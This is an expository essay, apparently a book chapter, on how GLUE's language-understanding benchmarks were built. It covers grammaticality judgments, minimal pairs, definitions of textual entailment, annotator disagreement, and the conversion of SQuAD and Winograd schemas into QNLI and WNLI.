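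In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) raise the related objection that if a model has to train on labels before the test, it is hard to distinguish the grammatical ability it already had from what it gained from the labels.

Warstadt and colleagues found that their models needed only 300 examples to learn much of what they could from CoLA. They concluded that the models mostly learned from the labels how to use grammatical knowledge they already had. But at least part of what the models learned was specific to the sources. Over 20 training runs, their average correlation with the labels was 0.348 on sentences from familiar publications and 0.223 on sentences from unfamiliar ones. When Warstadt and colleagues divided the publications in five other ways, the gap reached 0.162 in one case and slightly reversed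 in another.

Researchers have since built similar datasets for other languages. Beauchemin and Khoury (2025) introduced *QFrCoLA*, a dataset for Quebec French, and tested models on it and on seven others, including CoLA. Fine-tuned models generally did well. Large language models that received no training examples did worse on average than always answering "acceptable". These models may be poor at grammar, or the labels may follow conventions that have to be learned. The second explanation is plausible for the Quebec dataset, whose labels come from a government language office. One sentence labeled unacceptable contains "rencontrer les besoins", a phrase modeled on the English "meet the needs". CoLA deliberately left out rules of this kind.

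Researchers still use yes-or-no judgments to test new models. The grammar items in *M-GATE* (2026), written by professional linguists, cover features that a given language has but English lacks. The benchmark keeps items that are difficult for current frontier models.

### Comparing two sentences

Testing a language model on minimal pairs doesn't require a trained classifier. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. The model passes if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

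CoLA is poorly suited to comparing sentences that test the same grammatical point. When a linguist working with Niu and Penn grouped its first 2,010 sentences by grammatical point, there were 1,803 groups, so most sentences had no partner. Warstadt, Bowman and five others therefore built the benchmark *BLiMP* (2019), which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 types of contrast. Linguists wrote templates and a program filled them in. However, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), the sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings.

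The majority vote of 20 crowd workers matches the intended sentence in 88.6% of pairs. Ide and colleagues found that a model's score depends heavily on how it is tested. Llama-3-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 77.1% when they compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. It scored 88.9%, just above the human figure, when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". For the version of Llama-3 without that training, the same change lowered the score from 79.6% to 73.6%.

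BLiMP's labels have problems too. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reexamined the individual votes on 348 pairs. In 19 of them, at most half of the judges chose the sentence BLiMP labels acceptable. For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from", which BLiMP labels acceptable, and "James is apt to flee from", which it labels unacceptable.

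Tang and Qu found that having language models check the labels, though cheaper, biases the test. They combined the BLiMP pairs with 1,693 pairs in Quebec French and looked at those where most people supported the label. The ten models they tested did 18.9 percentage points worse on the pairs that an AI checker had rejected than on those it had accepted. Removing all the rejected pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, since it threw out many of the questions that people can answer and models can't.

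A minimal pair also shows only which of two sentences a model scores higher. The model might still classify both as grammatical or both as ungrammatical. Warstadt and colleagues had chosen single sentences for CoLA partly because linguistic theories make predictions about single sentences.

### A dispute over 80 sentences

An exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* came to focus on the choice between judging one sentence and comparing two. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) assembled 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. They showed each sentence ten times to three OpenAI models and asked whether it was "grammatically correct in English".

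In a test by Dentella and colleagues, the language models were right 57% of the time. They answered "yes" to about three quarters of the questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also gave different answers when asked about the same sentence again. The 80 people who took the test were more consistent and far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar.

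Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that a model could know the grammar of English without knowing what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. On this measure two of the same models, davinci2 and davinci3, were right nearly every time. The exception was center embedding (clauses nested inside each other, as in the sentence about the rat), where people were also below chance, at 47.1%.

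Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned the labels. Dentella and colleagues labeled "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical, but 43% of their own participants accepted sentences like it. On another set of sentences, one group of participants gave judgments that matched the labels, and a second group accepted every sentence. The sentences labeled ungrammatical in that set used "themselves" for one person, which is normal English for some speakers. Inattention would not explain such a clear split, and a single label can't be right for both groups.

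In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that the new test was easier. People can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one next to it. They reasoned that if probability reveals grammaticality, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cutoffs they found classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the models' original scores.

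The strongest evidence against the original conclusion comes from a different experiment that still used single sentences. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the exact instructions that people had received, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. Davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants. Leivada and colleagues found that the scoring had wrongly counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer. They give only this one example, so it is hard to say how much such replies affected the results.

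### Why no cutoff works

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that a cutoff should fail even for a model that has learned the grammar, because the probability of a sentence also depends on what it says. In their theory, a speaker chooses a message *m* with probability P(*m*) and usually words it correctly, but makes an error with some small probability ε. If there are *K* possible errors, the correct sentence *s* has a probability of about (1 − ε)P(*m*). The version *s*′ with one particular error has a probability of about ε(1 − ε)P(*m*)/*K*. Dividing the first by the second gives

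P(*s*) / P(*s*′) ≈ *K* / ε.

The message no longer affects the ratio, and since *K*/ε is large, the correct sentence should have the higher probability. For two sentences with different messages, however, the ratio also contains P(*m*)/P(*m*′), so the correct sentence can have the lower probability if its message is unusual enough. The language model GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon.

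Experiments by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues fit the theory. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. The researchers also pooled single sentences from five datasets, including CoLA, and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. The result never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, even after they adjusted the probabilities for sentence length and word frequency. The failure of the cutoff in the earlier dispute is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge, but it does show that sentence probability can't reliably label single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, as CoLA requires.

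This theory assumes that a sentence is either grammatical or not. It can still accommodate graded judgments, because some errors are more likely than others. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues found that larger differences in probability corresponded to larger differences in people's ratings. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) leaves open whether grammaticality itself has degrees, but notes that if it does, measures based on probability could predict them.

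For some constructions, two labels look too coarse whichever view is right. "What did Bill buy potatoes and?" is bad because English generally doesn't let a question word be moved out of one half of an "and" phrase. Yet many speakers accept "What did she go to the shop and buy?" *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) examines questions like this one, which join two verb phrases with "and" and which people find acceptable to varying degrees. The more acceptable people found a question, the more strongly language models connected the question word to its place in the sentence, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80.

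### Looking inside the model

Two papers from 2026 look for grammaticality in a language model's internal vectors rather than in its probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the vector that a language model computes at the end of the sentence.

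The probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than probability did on both CoLA and BLiMP, although it was not trained on linguists' labels. This partly addresses the concern that a classifier learns the task from CoLA's labels. On pairs where both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, the probe did worse than probability, as expected if it detects grammaticality rather than plausibility.

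Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe. They separately averaged the vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then measured how far a new sentence lay in the direction from one average to the other. Trained on examples from linguistics publications, the probe succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 contrasts for the smallest of 25 models and on 94% for the best.

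Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones to check that the probes weren't just detecting probability. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. The probes also responded somewhat to plausibility and other influences on acceptability, and Li and Kim describe the signal as a mixture in which grammaticality dominates. Grammaticality and acceptability, which CoLA conflates, are therefore only partly separate inside the models.

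A probe also gives each sentence a continuous score, which the researcher turns into a yes or a no. Li and Kim found that their probes were generally less accurate at labeling single sentences with a fixed cutoff than plain probabilities were at choosing between the two sentences of a pair.

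## Entailment: logical consequence or a reader's judgment

Each CoLA label applies to a single sentence. In GLUE's inference tasks, the label depends on whether one text follows from another, and the datasets' creators used "follows" in a different sense from logicians.

### Two definitions

In logic, a premise T entails a hypothesis H if H is true in every possible case where T is true. T contradicts H if they cannot both be true. The pair is neutral if H is true in some of the cases where T is true and false in others. A single counterexample, however far-fetched, defeats an entailment. The definition also has some odd results, such as that "A dog barked" entails "Every square has four sides", because the second sentence is true in every possible case.

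The other definition comes from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, which Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini started in 2004 as a series of contests for computer systems. Under this definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H if a person who reads T would typically infer that H is "most probably true". The reader may use ordinary background knowledge, and far-fetched counterexamples don't rule out entailment.

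Glickman, Dagan and Moshe Koppel tried to make this more precise with probabilities. On their account, T entails H if T makes H more likely:

P(H | T) > P(H).

This excludes the example of the square, which is certain with or without the dog. But "Ana bought a lottery ticket" also makes "Ana won the lottery" more likely, and nobody would infer that Ana won. A usable version must also require P(H | T) to be above some threshold, which has to be chosen.

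### Four pairs under both definitions

| Premise | Hypothesis | True in every case where the premise is true? | Would a typical reader infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana failed to lock the door. | Dana did not lock the door. | yes | yes |
| Facebook bought Instagram. | Facebook owns Instagram. | no | probably |
| Jack needed money, so he shook his piggy bank. To his disappointment, it made no sound. | Jack did not find any money. | no | yes |
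| The president was able to attend the meeting. | The president attended the meeting. | no | yes |

The definitions agree on the first pair, which depends only on the meaning of "fail". For any X and Y, "X failed to Y" entails "X did not Y". This is a rule in the sense of a pattern with variables, though it is specific to one verb. In *Word Play*, the linguist Lauri Karttunen lists other verbs and phrases that are just as regular. For example, "John managed to speak" entails that he spoke, and "John did not manage to speak" entails that he didn't.

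The second pair comes from a paper by Tim Fernando in Chatzikyriakidis and Kalouli's *Proceedings of the 3rd Natural Logic Meets Machine Learning Workshop (NALOMA III)* (2022). Facebook might have sold Instagram after buying it, so the hypothesis could be false. Fernando weakens the conclusion to say that the buyer *became* the owner, which buying does entail. If the hypothesis were "Facebook came to own Instagram", both definitions would give the same answer.

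*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) uses Marvin Minsky's piggy bank example to illustrate commonsense knowledge. A reader knows that piggy banks hold coins and that coins rattle, and so concludes that a silent one is empty. It could still contain a banknote, which wouldn't make much noise.

A logician can accommodate the piggy bank by adding background knowledge K and asking whether T and K together entail H. If K includes the statement that any money in the bank was in coins and would have rattled, T and K entail at least that the bank was empty. Deciding what belongs in K is difficult. Hardly anything interesting follows from a newspaper sentence if K contains too little, but if K contains everything a well-informed person knows, many hypotheses follow from K alone and the premise is not needed to infer them.

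The last pair depends on an implicature, something a speaker suggests without stating. Karttunen points out that the writer could add "but decided not to" without contradicting the sentence. If there is no reason to think otherwise, the reader is still entitled to conclude that the president attended, because the writer would normally have mentioned it if the president had stayed away. By contrast, the negated sentence "The president was not able to attend" strictly entails that the president did not attend.

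### The RTE challenges

Dagan and his colleagues chose the looser definition because they wanted a common test for systems that answered questions, searched documents or summarized news. Suppose someone asks who John Lennon's widow is, and a search finds a report that Yoko Ono unveiled a statue of her late husband, John Lennon. A question-answering system has to recognize that the report supports "Yoko Ono is John Lennon's widow", but it doesn't need to rule out every unlikely case in which the report is true and the answer is wrong.

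The second challenge, RTE2, took its pairs from applications of this kind. For question answering, annotators started with a question, such as how many inhabitants Slovenia has, and a passage that a system had found on the web. The passage mentioned Slovenia's 2 million inhabitants and its 5.5 thousand professional soldiers. The annotators made hypotheses by putting each number into a statement about the population. The passage entailed the statement with 2 million but not the one with 5.5 thousand.

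At least two people judged each pair, and three judged each pair in the test set. On average, two judges agreed on 89.2% of the test pairs. Since half of the pairs were entailments, two judges would agree about half the time by guessing. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement corrected for chance, is therefore about (0.892 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.78, which is fairly high.

The organizers then removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, 18.2% of the test set. They discarded another 25.5% as controversial, too difficult or redundant. The remaining pairs have clean labels partly because so many others were removed, and a system's score on them is little evidence of how it handles cases where readers differ.

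Some of the surviving labels are generous. In the first challenge, a text describing Yemen as an Arab and Islamic state counted as entailing that its national language is Arabic. Another text, which dated the first settlements at Jakarta to "perhaps as early as" the fifth century, counted as entailing the same statement without "perhaps". The Yemen label requires some knowledge of the world, but the Jakarta label is harder to defend because the hypothesis removes a doubt the writer expressed.

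Seventeen teams entered the first challenge, and the best accuracy was below 60%. The best systems reached 75% in the second challenge and 80% in the third, although the data changed each time. Wang and colleagues made GLUE's RTE task by combining the data from the first, second, third and fifth of the seven challenges. They left out the fourth dataset because it was not publicly available, and the last two because they did not fit the format.

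### The dispute over kinds of inference

In 2005 Annie Zaenen, Karttunen and Richard Crouch, linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), objected that the notion of inference behind some RTE examples was unclear. They preferred the name "textual inference" because many of the pairs were not entailments in the linguist's sense. Some depended on world knowledge and others on conversational implicatures like the one about the president.

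Others depended on conventional implicatures, which come with a particular word and don't affect whether the sentence is true. Karttunen gives the example "Even Bill agrees with Mary". The word "even" commits the writer to the view that Bill was unlikely to agree, but the sentence is true as long as he does. "John managed to speak" and "John did not manage to speak" both suggest that speaking was difficult for him. Zaenen and her colleagues wanted dataset builders to define these kinds of inference and keep them separate. Otherwise a score of 70% could mean that a system was good at word meanings but lacked world knowledge, or the reverse.

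The computer scientist Christopher Manning defended the looser approach. In *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk at Stanford, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires. In a paper the same year, he replied directly to the three linguists, arguing that a hypothesis should count as following from a text if people who are "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", but not semanticists, would be happy to infer it.

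Manning argued largely from the technology's intended use. In one of his examples, a customer writes that a Squeezebox, a device for playing music, regularly skips during playback. A support department would want to conclude that the customer has set up the device and can hear music through it. It would have no use for a system that withheld this conclusion because the customer might, for instance, be repeating what a neighbor had said.

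Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* that they wanted the data to show which pairs depended on implicatures and which on world knowledge. They were not asking anyone to exclude either kind.

This reply makes the two positions compatible in principle. A dataset can take its labels from ordinary readers and have experts note the kind of inference involved. Garoufi (2007), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Applied Textual Entailment*, did something like this for a considerable part of the RTE2 data. She marked, for example, whether a pair depended on synonyms, on working out what a pronoun referred to, or on more general reasoning. She also marked pairs in which the premise only reported the hypothesis as someone's claim, so that the inference held only for a reader who trusted the source. She questioned some of the official labels as well.

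The PARC group also built a system for the third challenge. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes how it turned each premise and hypothesis into a formal representation of its meaning, then looked for entailments and contradictions between the two. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch were co-authors. The group entered one version with a strict test for entailment and another with a looser test, so the distinction the three had argued for could at least be implemented in a program.

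Sorting inferences by kind is hard, however, even for an expert. Karttunen writes that "Bill failed to prevent John from taking a picture" entails that John took one. But his own table lists "prevent" among the expressions that reliably give an entailment only in the affirmative. If Bill prevented John from taking a picture, John didn't take one, but if Bill didn't prevent him, John may have taken one or may have lost interest. By that classification, the conclusion that John took a picture is only an invited inference, like the one about the president.

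People also agree more easily on an answer than on the reason for it. An optional part of the third RTE challenge asked systems to justify their decisions, and human judgments of the justifications varied widely. Manning was probably right that ordinary readers' answers were the more practical basis for a large dataset. His position assumes, though, that careful readers mostly give the same answer.

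### How SNLI and MNLI got their labels

The RTE datasets had hundreds of pairs each, too few to train a neural network from scratch. In 2015, Samuel Bowman, Gabor Angeli, Christopher Potts and Manning built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. GLUE recommends it as extra training data.

Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, rather than labeling pairs that had already been collected. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Paired with the original caption, these became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples.

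The photograph solved the problem of deciding whether two sentences refer to the same event. Bowman and his colleagues discuss the pair "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different boats, because both can then be true.

Neither policy works well everywhere. Without the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, ordinary sentences hardly ever contradict each other, and the only contradictions left involve sweeping statements such as "No boat has ever sunk". With the assumption, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event can't be both. Asking for captions of a single photo makes it natural to assume a shared event and mostly keeps such unrelated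 pairs out of the data.

Adina Williams, Nikita Nangia and Bowman adapted the method for MNLI's more varied premises. Workers read a line of text and wrote three sentences about it, using only the line and what they knew about the world. The first had to be "definitely correct about the situation or event in the line", the second possibly correct, and the third definitely incorrect.

These instructions mix the two definitions. "Definitely" sounds like the logician's standard, but workers may also use knowledge of the world, as in the RTE tradition, with no stated limit. The phrase "the situation or event" serves the same purpose as the photograph in SNLI. Because workers wrote the hypotheses themselves, the wording often contained clues to the label.

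Each training pair has the label that its writer was asked to produce. For the 40,000 development and test pairs, four more workers each chose a label without seeing the writer's. The official label is the one that at least three of these five people supported. All five agreed on 58.2% of the pairs, and 1.8% had no majority. GLUE leaves out the pairs with no majority, so its two MNLI test sets contain 19,643 pairs instead of 20,000.

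An individual worker's label matched the official one 88.7% of the time. As with the CoLA students, this figure is slightly inflated because each worker's own label counted toward the majority. Even so, a model that scores above 89% on MNLI predicts the majority label better than a typical worker does, which is not the same as being better at inference.

### Rules of language and conventions of annotation

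"Failed to lock" entails "did not lock", and "She bought a red bicycle" entails "She bought a bicycle". Both entailments are facts about English and hold independently of any dataset. Speakers and listeners regularly infer "attended" from "was able to attend", so this inference also belongs to language in a broad sense. However, it doesn't hold for every sentence of that form, because a speaker can cancel it. The inference from the silent piggy bank to the missing money depends on facts about coins.

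By contrast, the requirement that both sentences describe the same event is an annotation convention. It isn't arbitrary, because people usually look for a connection between consecutive sentences. But an English speaker who labels the boat pair "neutral" has not misunderstood either sentence. The threshold of three votes out of five, which removes 1.8% of pairs, is also a convention.

For RTE, GLUE merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment." Wang and colleagues did this for consistency, since some of the original challenges had two labels and others had three. The merger hides the difference between a hypothesis that the text rules out and one that it leaves open, which matters to a reader. Its advantage is that the boat pair gets the same label whether it describes one sinking or two.

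The effect on scores is probably small. Contradictions made up only about 10% of the test pairs in the third challenge. In the fourth, which GLUE doesn't use, the best system in the three-way task scored 68.5% with three labels and 72% after the organizers merged two of them.

A model trained on these datasets learns the rules and the conventions together, from the same labels. If it answers "contradiction" for the boat example, it may have learned something about oceans and sinking, but it has also learned SNLI's convention about events.

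### When readers disagree

Labeling by majority vote assumes that the minority is mistaken. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 pairs from five datasets, including RTE2, SNLI and MNLI. The raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of choosing a label.

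Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is only noise, in which case the ratings for a pair should form a single cluster around the right answer. They fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to each pair's ratings, then checked which better predicted ratings they had held back. The mixtures did better overall, and about one pair in five had a substantial second cluster.

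Two clusters of ratings are a more serious problem for a single label than one wide cluster. Suppose the slider runs from −50 to 50, and half the raters put a pair near 40 while the other half put it near −40. The average is about 0, which looks like "neutral", an answer none of them gave. A wide cluster around 0 has the same average, but in that case it describes the ratings reasonably well.

Adding raters and showing them more of the surrounding text did not remove the disagreement. A finer scale would not remove it either, because the raters already had one. Two people can both be quite sure of their answers and still disagree. For example, one careful reader will take "Some of the passengers were hurt" to mean that others were unhurt, while another will point out that the sentence doesn't say so. They are using different definitions of entailment, and neither has made a mistake.

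This weakens Manning's side of the earlier dispute, although Pavlick and Kwiatkowski share his preference for natural judgments over prescribed ones. They describe the usual approach as avoiding precise definitions and training models to "do what humans do", but their results show that humans don't always agree on an answer. They recommend scoring a model on how well it predicts the whole spread of human answers. BERT failed this test because the probabilities it assigned to the labels did not reflect the kind of disagreement found among people.

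Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal (2020) collected more data of this sort in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, with 100 new labels for each. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five people had agreed.

The most common of the 100 labels differed from the official one for about 25% of the SNLI pairs and about 30% of the MNLI pairs. These percentages apply only to contested pairs, so they don't mean that 30% of MNLI is mislabeled. They are roughly what one would expect when so few people vote on the official label. If 60% of all readers would choose "entailment" and 40% "neutral", a random group of five will have a majority for "neutral" about 32% of the time.

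Nie and colleagues then measured how far the models' probabilities were from the human votes. For two distributions *p* and *q* with midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

√(½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical. If people split 60 to 40 and a model is certain of the more popular label, the distance is about 0.40. Nie and colleagues estimated that two groups of people would be about 0.06 apart on the SNLI pairs and 0.07 apart on the MNLI pairs. The best models of the time were at about 0.22 on SNLI and about 0.3 on MNLI, where they did no better than giving each label a probability of one third.

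The same models almost always chose the most popular label when people largely agreed, but did little better than guessing when people were divided. Much of the remaining error on SNLI and MNLI therefore came from pairs where it is doubtful that one answer is right. An improvement of a point or two near the top of the MNLI leaderboard could reflect better inference or better prediction of the majority vote among five people.

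Some minority labels are still errors. In *VariErr NLI*, Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators relabeled 500 MNLI pairs and explained each label they gave. They later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense. If an annotator rejected their own earlier reasoning, that was good evidence of an error.

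One of the pairs concerned whether someone named Jerry follows a sport. An annotator had chosen "neutral", reasoning that Jerry could follow sports without having a favorite team. In the second round, two of the four annotators accepted this explanation and two rejected it, including the annotator who wrote it. Even a procedure designed to identify errors leaves some cases like this, where annotators split evenly over whether a reason is good.

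### Large language models and the spread of answers

By 2024, researchers seldom used NLI to compare large language models. In *Lost in Inference*, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2024) examined whether it was still useful for this by testing six models from the Llama and Mistral families on five NLI benchmarks, including SNLI and MNLI. Larger models generally did better, and scores rose during training. Some of the benchmarks were not close to being solved, so NLI could still distinguish better models from weaker ones.

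They also compared the models' probabilities with the human votes in ChaosNLI. The larger models came closer to the human distribution than the smaller ones, but they were still much further from it than one group of people is from another.

Beiduo Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, gave language models a few experts' explanations for their labels and had them estimate how a large crowd would vote. The explanations made the estimates significantly better. But when the researchers trained smaller models on these estimates, the results were inconsistent. Two sets of estimates could be equally far from the human votes on average and still produce noticeably different models.

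In a follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen and colleagues replaced the experts' explanations with ones written by a language model. These worked about as well, as long as the model was told which labels people had chosen. The models could give plausible reasons for a disagreement, but people still had to identify which labels were in dispute.

Training models to reason at length may not close the gap. Jingwei Ni and colleagues (2025) compared ways of having language models predict annotators' disagreement on tasks other than NLI. Models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check did worse when they reasoned before answering, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human preferences. Rewarding only the one correct answer doesn't train a model to track other answers that people would defend, so a similar result is plausible for NLI, though their experiments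 don't establish it.

All of these comparisons treat a model's probabilities as shares of a vote among readers. A probability of 0.6 for "entailment" may be a prediction that 60% of readers would choose that label, or it may reflect the model's uncertainty about its own answer. Accuracy on MNLI is the same in both cases, because GLUE records only the label with the highest probability.

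## Question answering and pronoun resolution rewritten as entailment

MNLI and RTE were entailment datasets from the start. Wang and colleagues made QNLI from questions about Wikipedia articles and WNLI from pronoun puzzles, rewriting both as sentence pairs. They drew on the older idea that many language abilities amount to judging whether one text follows from another.

### The idea that tasks reduce to entailment

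Dagan, Glickman and Magnini argued for this idea in the first paper of the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) from PASCAL, the research network behind the RTE challenges. They thought that groups working on different applications kept running into the same problem of recognizing one meaning in many wordings. The question about John Lennon's widow is one example. Summarization is another, because a summarizer can leave out a sentence that the rest of the summary already entails. In translation, a correct translation and a reference translation should entail each other. They offered this as a hypothesis, and hoped that one program for judging entailment could eventually serve all these applications.

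*Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) used the same idea for diagnosis. A score on SNLI doesn't show which aspects of meaning a model handles well, so the researchers converted three more specialized datasets into entailment pairs and trained the same neural network on each. It got 80.5% right on paraphrases and 80.6% on the roles that people and things play in an event, but only 49.5% on pronouns, which is no better than chance. An earlier system by Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng, which ranked the possible referents of each pronoun, had reached 73.1% on the same pronoun problems in their original form. The gap was an early warning that models might struggle with pronoun problems rewritten as entailment, although the two systems were too different for the comparison to isolate the effect of the conversion.

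In principle, a perfect judge of entailment could answer the question about Lennon's widow by testing every possible answer. But an imperfect model's score on the converted task may not predict well how it would do on the original, because a conversion can change what information the model has, which answers it may give and which shortcuts work.

### QNLI

Wang and colleagues built QNLI from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which annotators wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In SQuAD, a system has to find the words in the paragraph that answer the question. For QNLI, Wang and colleagues paired each question with every sentence of its paragraph, and the model only has to decide whether that sentence contains the answer.

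An invented example is the question "When did the bridge open to traffic?" The sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932" contains the answer, but "Engineers closed the bridge to traffic in 1988" does not, although it has a date and most of the same words.

Word overlap is an obvious shortcut here, so Wang and colleagues first dropped pairs in which the question and the sentence had few words in common. They then measured how similar each sentence was to the question by averaging the vectors of its words. They kept all the cases where the most similar sentence was not the answer, and an equal number where it was the answer but another sentence was almost as similar. A model that always picks the most similar sentence should therefore be right only about half the time.

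Other simple cues probably remained. One baseline represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order, and it still scored 72.1% on QNLI, compared with 79.8% for the best baseline. A classifier could get some examples right by learning that questions with "when" go with sentences that contain years, without checking what happened in those years.

The first release of QNLI also had a flaw that let models solve an easier task than the intended one. Wang and colleagues mention the flaw in a footnote without explaining it, and say that the updated release removes it. But teams went on simplifying the task by ranking the candidate sentences, as MT-DNN had. *RoBERTa* reports 98.9% on the test set with this method and 94.7% on the development set when the model judged each pair alone. The higher figure comes from several models combined, so ranking may not explain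 the whole difference.

### Can a sentence entail a question?

Both definitions of entailment from the previous section require a hypothesis that can be true. The question "When did the bridge open to traffic?" is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking nothing entails it.

The RTE annotators avoided this problem by turning each question and a proposed answer into a statement, as with the population of Slovenia. Demszky, Guu and Liang automated this step in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) and produced over 500,000 pairs from five datasets, including SQuAD. The conversion is harder than it looks. For example, their hand-written rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", while a neural network trained on people's rewritings correctly chose "on".

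QNLI skips this step and uses the bare question as the hypothesis. Reading the question as the statement "The bridge opened to traffic at some time" doesn't make the labels match entailment. The sentence about 1988 should be labeled "not entailment", but it entails that statement, since engineers can only close a bridge to traffic if it has already opened.

A better reading is that the sentence must entail some specific answer, such as "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932". This makes sense of the labels, but the model then has to find the answer as well as judge whether it follows. This reading also fails for sentences that depend on their neighbors. "It opened in 1932", for example, contains the answer but doesn't, on its own, entail anything about a bridge. The annotators of the first RTE challenge replaced such pronouns with the nouns they referred to, but Wang and colleagues describe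 no similar step for QNLI. QNLI is therefore best understood as a test of finding the sentence that answers a question, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can judge entailment.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the first example. The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

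A proper Winograd schema must not be solvable from the meanings of single words or from which words usually occur together. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is unsuitable because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast is also unsuitable, because "fast" occurs more often with "racecar" than with "school bus". Ernest Davis wrote most of the early examples, at a rate of about three an hour.

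Having two versions of each schema protects against shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun or the nearest one, or uses any other cue that doesn't depend on the changed word, will pick the same noun in both versions and so be right in exactly one. In a 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance.

### What the conversion to WNLI changed

To make WNLI, Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each possible referent and asked whether the original sentence entails the result. Here is the trophy schema in that form:

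| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large. | The trophy is too large. | entailment |
| The same | The suitcase is too large. | not entailment |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small. | The trophy is too small. | not entailment |
| The same | The suitcase is too small. | entailment |

"Entailment" is a reasonable word for the task in WNLI, unlike in QNLI, because once a reader works out what "it" refers to, the hypothesis repeats part of the premise.

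The problem is that GLUE grades each row separately, so a model can answer "not entailment" on all four rows and get two right without choosing a referent for either pronoun. The original question, "What is too large, the trophy or the suitcase?", requires the model to choose one. Always answering "not entailment" scores even higher on WNLI's test set, where it is the correct label for 95 of the 146 rows.

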